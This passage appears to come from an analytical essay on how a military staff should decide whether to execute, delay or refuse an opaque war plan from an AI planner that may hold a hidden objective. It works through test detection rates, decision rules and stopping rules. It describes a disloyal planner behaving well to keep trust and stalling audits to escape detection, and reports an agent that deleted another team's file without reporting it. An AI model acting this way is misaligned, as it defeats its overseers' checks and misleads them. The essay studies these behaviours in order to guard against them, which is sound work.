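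Executing now is worth (1 − h) × 100 − h × 900, or 100 − 1,000h. Suppose the alternative is a three-day wait for a test with a detection rate of 94 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. A loyal planner passes 97 percent of the time and its plan is then worth 90, for an average of 87.3. A disloyal planner passes 6 percent of the time and causes a loss of 900, for an average loss of 54. Waiting is therefore worth:

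(1 − h) × 87.3 − h × 54 = 87.3 − 141.3h

Delaying is worth more than executing now when h is above 12.7/858.7, or about 1.5 percent. It is worth more than refusing, which is worth 0, when h is below 87.3/141.3, or about 62 percent. The commander should delay when h is between these two values, execute when it is lower, and refuse when it is higher.

At the ordinary chat audit's detection rate of 35.5 percent, the average loss from a disloyal planner rises to 580.5, and waiting is worth 87.3 − 667.8h. The range of h in which waiting is best shrinks to 3.8–13 percent.

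For other figures, the limits are easiest to write as odds, h/(1 − h):

Lower limit = [1 − d × (1 − f)] × G / (s × L)

Upper limit = d × (1 − f) × G / [(1 − s) × L]

The two limits meet when s equals 1 − d × (1 − f), which is 12.7 percent in the example. This is the share of a loyal plan's benefit lost to the delay and false alarms together. A test that detects a smaller share of disloyal planners is not worth a three-day wait at any credence.

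The same method gives limits for the loss. The last column of the table shows the losses for which waiting is best when the credence stays at 5 percent. The third column adds the earlier 5 percent risk of an enemy first strike with a loss of 400, assuming the commander runs this risk only by waiting.

| Test | Credences for which waiting is best | The same, with the risk of an enemy strike | Losses for which waiting is best (h = 5%) |
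|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 1.1% to 100% | 3.3% to 78% | Above 190 |
| 94% detection, 3% false alarms | 1.5% to 62% | 3.8% to 48% | 257 to about 27,600 |
| 58% detection, 3% false alarms | 2.4% to 19% | 6.1% to 14% | 416 to about 3,900 |
| 35.5% detection, 3% false alarms | 3.8% to 13% | 9.8% to 10.1% | 680 to about 2,600 |

Two officers who put the credence at 2 percent and 50 percent should both want to wait for the 94 percent test. If only the 35.5 percent test is available, the first should execute the plan and the second should refuse. A better test therefore makes their disagreement about the credence less important. The risk of an enemy strike has the opposite effect, and it leaves almost no range of credences for which the weakest test is worth waiting for.

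The detection rates are also doubtful because they come from experiments on planted behaviours. But each range in the second column lies inside the one above it. If the staff are confident that the credence is between 4 and 13 percent, and that the test is at least as good as the weakest one in the table, they can recommend waiting without working out exactly how good the test is. They could not do this if the strike risk were included.

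### What can anchor the credence

The most direct evidence for the probability of disloyalty would be a record of earlier planners that people had observed through whole operations and checked for hidden objectives, but no public record of this kind exists. If the true rate of disloyalty were h, the chance that all n planners in such a record were loyal would be (1 − h)ⁿ. For h at 1.5 percent, this falls to 5 percent when n is about 200, so a staff would need roughly 200 clean cases before it could be fairly confident that the credence belonged below the range for the 94 percent test. Two hundred operations by the same planner would count for much less, because a disloyal planner might behave well in all of them.

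The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

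These rates do not measure the probability that a planner has a hidden objective. If the commander used them as credences anyway, the decision would depend on which model wrote the plan. With the 94 percent test on offer, the commander would execute a plan from GPT-6.2 Astra at once, wait if it came from Claude Fable 5.2, and refuse it if it came from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one of the cases behind the rates, in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent did harm to complete the task its user had set, whereas a planner with a hidden objective would use the task to get something else.

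The cheating rate is also measured per run, while disloyalty is a property of the model, so cheating in one run out of 125 does not mean a model has a 1 in 125 chance of being disloyal. It could be a loyal model that occasionally takes shortcuts, or a disloyal one that usually behaves well on minor tasks like file storage to avoid losing trust.

Cheating rates also vary with the situation. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when the instructions forbade cheating in the strictest terms, although four models cheated more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed agents in networks of 256, where 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Measured rates may also be too low. UK AISI treats its own figures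 as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looks for cheating can miss some.

Cheating may still be evidence of a planner's aims. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such a model will cause more trouble when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If cheating does predict worse behaviour, the staff can treat a high cheating rate as a weak alarm. If, as a guess, a high rate is twice as common among disloyal planners as among loyal ones, it would raise the credence that the planner is disloyal from 5 to 9.5 percent. If a low rate were half as common among disloyal planners, it would reduce the credence to 2.6 percent, and the commander should no longer wait for the 35.5 percent test. The staff still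 need a starting credence, because the tracker can only adjust it.

Developers' risk reports are more relevant to the commander's question. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered "decision sabotage" in major governments, in which a model uses its control over what officials read to push decisions towards its own interests. Anthropic did not believe the model had aims that would lead it to do this. But it had used only "a few very lightweight assessments" to check whether a government setting would change the model's behaviour, and it acknowledged it could see little of how governments use its models.

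That report also assumed that no major government relied on Claude heavily enough for the model to have much influence over high-stakes decisions. If Kane and Chaudhry are right about Claude's part in choosing targets in Iran at the end of the same month, the assumption needs to be reconsidered.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, unnoticed misalignment across many settings. A staff officer would have to turn those words into a number. The US intelligence community's written standard for its analysts uses "very unlikely" for probabilities between 5 and 20 percent. Over that whole range, the commander should wait for the 94 percent test if it is available. With only the 35.5 percent test, the commander should wait if the probability is below 13 percent and refuse the plan if it is higher. Someone who took the phrase to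 mean 1 percent would execute the plan now.

As *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, much of Anthropic's argument rests on not having seen such misalignment, which is good evidence only if the models are poor at concealing it. Outside review has not yet supplied the missing evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR, using only Anthropic's own report, and called their review relatively lightweight.

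In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The model had worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, each time to finish the user's task rather than to pursue an aim of its own. These findings are reassuring about ordinary office and coding work, but they do not give the probability that an unexplained war plan serves a hidden objective. Measured rates also depend heavily on what one counts, as the gap between 0.01 percent and the figures in Gray Swan's tracker shows.

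The 5 percent in the example is therefore a judgement. A staff would do better to report a range and the decisions it allows than to defend a single figure.

### Whether a large imagined loss always favours delay

A critic could say that this kind of reasoning is biased towards delay. Nobody can rule out an enormous loss from a disloyal planner, and a large enough loss will outweigh any benefit from acting now.

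This is right about the comparison between waiting and executing, because a larger loss always makes executing now less attractive. But the commander can also refuse. Suppose the loss is 9,000 instead of 900, with the credence still at 5 percent:

- Executing now is worth 95 − 450 = −355.
- Waiting for the 35.5 percent test and acting on its result is worth 82.9 − 290.3, or about −207.
- Waiting for the 94 percent test is worth 82.9 − 27, or about 56.
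- Refusing is worth 0.

If the staff have only the weak test, the commander should refuse the plan today, because the test could not change the decision. A clean result would leave the credence at 3.4 percent, and with so much to lose, the plan is worth executing only if the credence is below about 1 percent. Waiting is worthwhile only if the test's detection rate is above about 82 percent. At a loss of 90,000, even the 94 percent test is too weak. Inflating the loss therefore favours delay only up to a point that depends on the test, and beyond that it favours giving up the plan.

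The critic may reply that refusal is just a longer delay, and that an anxious staff can still block any plan by imagining something terrible. The second objection is valid. An officer who dislikes the plan can turn a recommendation to wait for the weak test into a refusal just by raising the estimated loss from 900 to 2,600. Nobody could show from experience that 2,600 is wrong, since no one has a record of what disloyal military planners do.

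The staff can make it harder to inflate the estimated loss by asking which step of the plan would cause it, which forces or systems it would affect, and why nobody could stop it partway. A loss that no one can trace through the plan's orders should not enter the calculation at ten times the size of a loss that someone can trace. Physical limits on the planner's software, which correspond to the cap in Fudenberg and Liang's model, help more than argument does.

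They should also look just as hard for losses from inaction. Suppose the next-best plan carries a 5 percent chance of a defeat with a loss of 9,000, which a loyal version of the AI's plan would prevent. The gain from a loyal plan then rises by 450, from 100 to 550. With the loss from a disloyal plan still at 9,000, executing now is worth 72.5 instead of −355, and waiting for the weak test is worth about 166, so the commander should now wait rather than refuse. Adding a second invented disaster doesn't make the analysis more reliable, but it shows that the refusal came from imagining disaster on only one side.

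### Worst-case and weighted rules

If the credence is so doubtful, a commander may prefer a rule that does not use it. The usual rules need only the average result of each choice for each kind of planner:

| Choice | Planner is loyal | Planner is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| Execute now | 100 | −900 |
| Wait for the 94% test | 87.3 | −54 |
| Wait for the 35.5% test | 87.3 | −580.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

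The plain worst-case rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Here it selects refusal, whose worst result is 0. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it would still select refusal if the test caught 99 percent of disloyal planners, or if the chance of disloyalty were one in a million. The rule is also very sensitive to which results the staff put in the table. If they gave refusal a worst result of −1,000 because the next-best plan might fail completely, but added no corresponding result for the other choices, the rule would favour executing the plan over refusing it.

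In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a milder version, which allows a range of probabilities and judges each choice by its lowest expected value within that range. If the staff agree only that the credence is between 1 and 20 percent, the worst case for every choice except refusal is 20 percent. At that credence, executing is worth −100, waiting for the strong test 59, and waiting for the weak test −46. By this rule, the commander should wait if the strong test is available and otherwise refuse.

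Minimax regret, which picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest, gives the same answer. Regret is the difference between the outcome of a choice and the best outcome the commander could have got by knowing the truth. Refusing a loyal plan causes a regret of 100, and executing a disloyal one causes a regret of 900. The strong test has a largest regret of 54, the smallest of any choice. The weak test has a largest regret of 580.5, so if the strong test is unavailable, refusal is better, at 100. Unlike the plain worst-case rule, minimax regret counts a lost opportunity as a harm.

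Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that a decision-maker should take a weighted average of the best and worst results, giving the worst more weight the more pessimistic they are. If w is the weight on the worst result, executing is worth 100 − 1,000w. This is the expected-value formula with w in place of h, so the break-even ranges are the same. A commander who weights the best and worst results equally should wait for the strong test, which is worth 16.7, but refuse the plan if only the weak test is available, since waiting for that is worth −247.

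But w describes the commander's temperament, so evidence about the planner, such as a clean audit that lowers h, does not change it. The rule also gives a strange result if the staff use the single best and worst outcomes instead of the averages in the table. Waiting for an imperfect test can then end anywhere from +90 to −900, and executing anywhere from +100 to −900. Executing looks better at every weight, so under the rule no commander would wait for a test that could fail, however rarely.

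### Robustness and the promising novelty

In *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, the engineer Ben-Haim describes an "innovation dilemma", in which a new option looks better than the familiar one but could also turn out much worse because people understand it less well. The choice between an opaque plan and the staff's next-best plan fits this description closely. Ben-Haim proposes "robust satisficing", in which decision-makers first settle what result they must achieve, then choose the option that would still achieve it despite the largest error in their understanding.

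Ben-Haim's historical case is Israel's decision to attack in June 1967. On the best available reading, the Egyptian build-up in Sinai resembled one in February 1960 that had ended when Egypt withdrew, so holding back looked like the better choice. But if that reading was even moderately wrong, an Arab first strike on Israel's few airfields could have been disastrous. Attacking looked worse on that reading but depended less on guessing Egypt's intentions correctly. On 4 June, 12 of 14 ministers voted for war. Ben-Haim claims only that they could have reasoned in his terms, not that they did. The success of the attack is weak evidence that the method was right.

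The search for robustness favoured acting in this case, which also bears on the charge of bias. Ben-Haim shows that greater uncertainty can favour either acting or waiting, depending on which option it affects. Doubts about the planner count against executing the plan, while doubts about what the enemy will do in the next three days count against waiting.

He avoids probabilities and does not expect analysts to put numbers on his curves, but the worked example is simple enough to allow it. Let R be the required result, measured in the example's units above the next-best plan. A choice's robustness is the highest credence at which its expected value still reaches R. Robustness is (100 − R)/1,000 for executing now and (87.3 − R)/141.3 for the strong test.

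| Required result (R) | Execute now | Wait for the 94% test | Wait for the 35.5% test | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 62% | 13% | Any credence |
| 30 | 7% | 41% | 8.6% | Never enough |
| 60 | 4% | 19% | 4.1% | Never enough |
| 80 | 2% | 5.2% | 1.1% | Never enough |

Refusing does as well as the next-best plan whatever the planner's motives, so a commander who needs no more than that should refuse. If the commander must do better by 30, perhaps because the next-best plan would leave a city exposed, refusing is not enough, but waiting for the strong test would meet the requirement up to a credence of 41 percent. Here the robust choice differs from the worst-case choice, as Ben-Haim says it can. Someone who must achieve a demanding result should not use the worst-case rule, even when the uncertainty is large. If the requirement is 60, executing now and waiting for the weak test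 both fall short at the staff's own estimate of 5 percent, so the strong test is the only sound option left.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that this method measures outwards from an estimate that its users admit may be badly wrong. The objection matters little for the credence, since the staff can check every value from 0 to 100 percent, but it matters more for the loss, which has no upper limit. With the credence at 5 percent and a requirement of 30, executing meets the requirement for losses up to 1,300, and waiting for the strong test meets it for losses up to about 17,600. These limits rank the two choices but give no reason to think that the true loss is below either figure.

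| Rule | If the 94% test is available | If only the 35.5% test is available |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at a credence of 5% | Wait | Wait |
| Worst case | Refuse | Refuse |
| Worst expected value for credences of 1% to 20% | Wait | Refuse |
| Smallest possible regret | Wait | Refuse |
| Equal weight on best and worst | Wait | Refuse |
| Robustness, required result of 0 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Robustness, required result of 30 | Wait | Wait |

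With the strong test, only the two rules that treat the next-best plan as good enough lead to refusal. With the weak test, the decision depends mostly on the commander's attitude to risk, and improving the test would do more to settle it than debating the rules. If the staff cannot improve the test in time, they can at least ask the commander whether the next-best plan would be good enough. The commander can answer without guessing the planner's motives, and the answer determines which of the last two rows applies.

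## Ending the wait and assigning the decision

A commander should wait for another period only while the expected value of the evidence it will bring exceeds what the period costs. The staff have to repeat this comparison at the end of every period, because by then the credence, the surviving benefit and the remaining tests have all changed. A commander who would otherwise execute the plan should wait again if:

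h × s × L − (1 − h) × f × d₂ × G > (1 − h) × (d₁ − d₂) × G + q × K

Here d₁ is the share of the plan's benefit that remains now, and d₂ is the share that will remain after another period. The left side is the value of the next test, calculated as before, and the right side is the loss from another period of delay, including the risk of an enemy first strike. A commander who would otherwise refuse the plan should wait again only if a clean result could change that decision.

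Suppose the staff spend the first three days on the test with a 58 percent detection rate and a 3 percent false-alarm rate, and it raises no alarm. The credence that the planner is disloyal falls from 5 to 2.2 percent, and executing the plan is then worth 67.9. Waiting three more days would reduce the benefit of a loyal plan from 90 to 81. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, waiting for it is worth 68.4. If it repeats the first test, it will again raise no alarm, whether or not the planner is loyal, and waiting is worth 59.1.

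The second wait therefore gains about 0.5 if the new test is independent and loses 8.8 if it is not, so the staff would have to be about 95 percent sure of independence to justify waiting. A 0.1 percent chance of an enemy strike causing a loss of 400 would cancel nearly all of the 0.5 gain. In practice, the commander should execute the plan on the third day.

| Wait | Credence before it | Value of the evidence | Cost of the delay | Better choice |
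|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 23.5 | 9.5 | Wait |
| Second, independent test | 2.2% | 9.3 | 8.8 | Wait, by a small margin |
| Second, repeated test | 2.2% | 0 | 8.8 | Execute |
| Third, independent test | 1.0% | 2.9 | 8.0 | Execute |

The evidence loses value faster than the delay gets cheaper, because each clean result leaves less suspicion for the next test to remove.

The staff should compare whole sequences of tests, because looking only one test ahead can make a commander stop too early. Suppose the staff have two independent tests, each taking a day and a half, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. A single alarm raises the credence from 5 percent to only 8.7 percent, so the commander would execute the plan anyway, and the first test looks worthless. But two alarms raise the credence to 15 percent. If the commander refuses only after both,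 the three days are worth 55.6, compared with 50 for executing at once.

An alarm does not always end the wait either. After an alarm from the 58 percent test, the credence is about 50 percent, and the commander should refuse unless a better test is available. A second 58 percent test would not help, because even a clean result would leave the credence at 31 percent. Waiting for the 94 percent test is worth 11.7, because a clean result would lower the credence to 5.9 percent. The stopping rule therefore allows an appeal to a much stronger test, so the appeals might never end.

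### Whether the organisation would really refuse

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that investing in stages does not by itself give a firm an option. The firm must also be able to abandon the project after bad news, so a firm that would continue regardless has overvalued the first stage.

They give several reasons why firms carry on. A failed trial cannot prove that a project is hopeless, because more time or a different market might still rescue it. Managers whose careers depend on one project also see more promise in it than executives who oversee many. At one technology firm, "death row" meant projects that the firm had formally recognised should end but kept reprieving.

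An opaque plan could survive in the same way. About half of the alarms from the 58 percent test are false, so an officer who wants the attack can always ask for another run. If the staff rerun the test after an alarm and accept any clean result, they will stop only 34 percent of disloyal planners with one retry and 20 percent with two, assuming the runs are independent.

The calculation can include this weakness. Let r be the probability that headquarters really does refuse the plan after an alarm, whether the alarm is true or false. Waiting for the 58 percent test is then worth:

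40.5 + 23.5 × r

This is more than 50 only if r is above about 40 percent. The minimum r is 24 percent for the 94 percent test and 71 percent for the 35.5 percent test.

Adner and Levinthal recommend strict deadlines and criteria fixed in advance, but admit that firms that follow this advice may waste unexpected discoveries. In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow call the focus on abandonment "unnecessarily restrictive". They point out that a firm can also change a project's scale or purpose, and that what it learns may give it good reason to change its criteria. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal reply that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as a mere problem of implementation.

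Fixed criteria suit the commander better than they suit many firms. A firm developing a technology may discover an unexpected market, whereas the staff are trying to answer one question, and their efforts do not change the answer. They may still learn something unexpected, such as that the suspicious behaviour involves only the routing software. They could then propose a version of the plan without that software, but they should treat it as a new plan and not as a reason to ignore the alarm.

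Events will rarely show whether a refusal was right. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, explains that past reliability is least helpful when an AI produces plans, because nobody can know beforehand whether a plan will work. Even afterwards, a failed plan may have been the best available, and a successful one may have rested on a spurious pattern. Superiors should therefore judge an officer who refuses a plan by whether the agreed evidence supported the refusal.

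### What to settle before the wait begins

The commander should put five decisions in writing while nobody yet knows the test results. For the worked example, they might be:

| Decision | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Evidence sought | One 58 percent audit of the version of the planner that wrote the plan |
| Result that means refusal | An alarm, as the staff defined it before the audit |
| Deadline | The end of the third day |
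| Default if there is no result by then | Refuse, and carry out the next-best plan |
| Who may stop the plan | The commander, or a named officer outside the planning team |

The planner's version matters because a vendor may update the planner during the wait, and the staff would then be testing a different system. If they want to allow an appeal after an alarm, they should name the stronger test now and set a separate deadline for it. The main deadline should leave time for orders to reach the forces and should not depend on the planner's estimate of how long the opportunity will last.

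The default is the hardest of the five to choose. If the test is unfinished on the third day for reasons unrelated to the planner, the credence is still 5 percent. Executing is then worth 40.5 and refusing 0, which seems to favour executing by default. But a disloyal planner that knew of this default could escape detection by stalling the test, perhaps by answering slowly or creating a supply problem that called the testers away.

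Suppose one test in ten fails to finish for ordinary reasons. If disloyal planners never stall the test, waiting is worth 61.7 when the default is to execute and 57.6 when it is to refuse. If they always stall it, waiting is worth only 38.2 when the default is to execute. Refusing by default removes the motive to stall, so waiting is still worth at least 57.6. Refusal is the better default if a disloyal planner has more than about a 17 percent chance of being able to stall the test.

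People can also stall. If the plan goes ahead unless someone objects in time, its supporters benefit whenever a meeting is delayed. Letting the plan lapse without a clean result gives them a reason to get the test finished.

Someone whose career does not depend on the plan should have the power to stop it, for the reason Adner and Levinthal give about project managers. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. A similar rule for whole plans would keep each officer from assuming that another had checked the plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use AI advice, which is easier before a crisis than during one.

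### Deference and hesitation

Even with these rules, people may ignore an alarm because they trust the AI too much, which psychologists call "automation bias". They may also refuse a plan that the tests have cleared because they trust the AI too little, which is called "algorithm aversion".

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred strongly to a robot's advice in a simulated drone mission. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's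 opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their first answers had been right 72.1 percent of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, close to chance. They deferred even though the robot had said it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. Those who changed their answers had been less confident at first than those who did not. This is worrying for opaque plans, because nobody on the staff will feel sure of their own judgement.

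If a headquarters overturned its own alarms 58.3 percent of the time because the planner disagreed with them, r would be 41.7 percent and waiting for the 58 percent test would be worth 50.3, so almost all the benefit of the wait would be gone. This is only an illustration, because the experiment used a difficult memory task, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real military targeting. A staff with three days and a written rule should do better than someone guessing about an image they saw for less than a second.

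Military education may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave a target identification task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. But cadets are not experienced commanders, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the comparison cannot show that the cadets' training caused the difference.

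Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when an automated system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A staff may therefore be most tempted to dismiss the alarms of a planner that has produced a long run of good plans.

The evidence of hesitation comes mainly from a Carnegie Endowment exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes how participants responded to a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations, and to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions down, although its promoters expect it to speed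 them up.

The participants were technology and regional experts, not serving leaders, and the article does not measure how much time they lost. The exercise also suggested that groups might defer to the AI too readily. One expert compared having it in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that such prestige could silence people who disagree. They think prior training and experience with the system may determine whether a group hesitates or defers too much.

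Kahn and colleagues describe the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as a real case of misplaced distrust. They write that the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

In the worked example, hesitation can cancel the benefit of testing as completely as deference can. Executing at the start would have been better if the commander refused more than 22 percent of the plans that the 58 percent test had cleared. It would also have been better if every clean result led to six more days of discussion that produced no new evidence, because the value of the wait would fall from 64.0 to 48.3.

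### The pressure for speed in 2026

US policy in 2026 favours adopting AI quickly. A strategy memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It ordered the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. It also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and began a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

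The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on 5 June. It calls for national security staff to have access to the most advanced models "without delay", but requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It keeps commanders accountable for using AI lawfully, and gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways had criticised the existing directive for leaving out systems that only advise commanders, which would include the planner.

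NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects operations from vendor interference, but it also means that a commander should not count on the vendor to step in if the AI planner turns out to be disloyal.

Defenders of the policy argue that the side that adopts AI faster will win. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Secretary Pete Hegseth called obstacles such as testing and contracting rules "operational risks", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A later strategy covering warships and Marine units repeats the January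 judgement about imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that events across land, sea, air, space and computer networks now move too fast for people to follow unaided, so the advantage goes to whoever can act coherently at machine speed. But she also sees a place for direct human control in "commitment-sensitive decisions", because it provides legal clarity and helps to control escalation. Executing an opaque plan that cannot be recalled would surely be one of these decisions.

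Among the critics, Kane and Chaudhry think removing many of the barriers was long overdue, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it fields. On 1 May it increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without adding enough evaluation staff or facilities to match. It then missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry expect hasty evaluation to defeat its purpose, because operators will bypass systems if nobody has worked out how they fail. They attribute the one-month target to NSPM-11, although it comes from the January memorandum.

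The privacy group EPIC is concerned instead with how the government may use AI. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That complaint would apply even if every planner were loyal.

Neither side has published measurements that would settle the dispute, and the answer probably depends on the task. A model that drafts routine reports can do limited damage before someone replaces it, so fielding it quickly may well be right. For the plan in the example, the expected loss from a disloyal planner is 45 and the loss from three days of delay is 9.5, so the commander would choose wrongly by following the January judgement if a good test were available.

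Neither memorandum forbids a three-day wait. The 30-day target makes such a wait more necessary, because it leaves more of the testing to the commander's staff. The target also makes a real refusal less likely if officers come to regard every test as an obstacle.

### What Article 57 requires

The law of war limits what the commander may do at some steps in the plan, regardless of what the calculation recommends. The main rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that its targets are military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

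Even after ordering an attack, commanders must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A rule that the plan goes ahead by default when the deadline passes cannot override this duty, nor can a calculation that another day of checking isn't worth the delay. Time pressure still matters, because states generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

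Article 57 does not require a commander to know why a plan should work. The staff can verify that a supply hub is a military target by looking at it, even if they cannot explain why the planner chose it. Comparing harm with advantage is harder. If a strike on the hub would kill civilians and nobody can say what it contributes to the campaign, the commander has little basis for judging whether those deaths would be excessive. The lack of an explanation can therefore be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

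An alarm about the planner does not by itself oblige the commander to cancel a strike, because a disloyal planner may still have named a genuine military target. But if the staff used the planner's information to identify the target, they should verify the target again from other sources.

These duties cover attacks, which Article 49 of the same treaty defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Moving the reserves or giving the planner's software control of the supply routes is not an attack, so the duties to verify and cancel do not apply. Article 57 also contains a duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which covers all military operations, including troop movements. That duty would affect a decision to send troops through a crowded town, but would not require anyone to check the planner's motives.

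More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but have not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are not parties either. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duties to verify targets and to cancel unlawful attacks part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

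In the worked example, these rules would apply to the strikes on the supply hubs. The last point at which the commander can turn back without losing too much comes earlier, just before the order reassigning the routing officers. Article 57 doesn't require anyone to stop and check the planner at that point, so the commander's own written conditions must require it.
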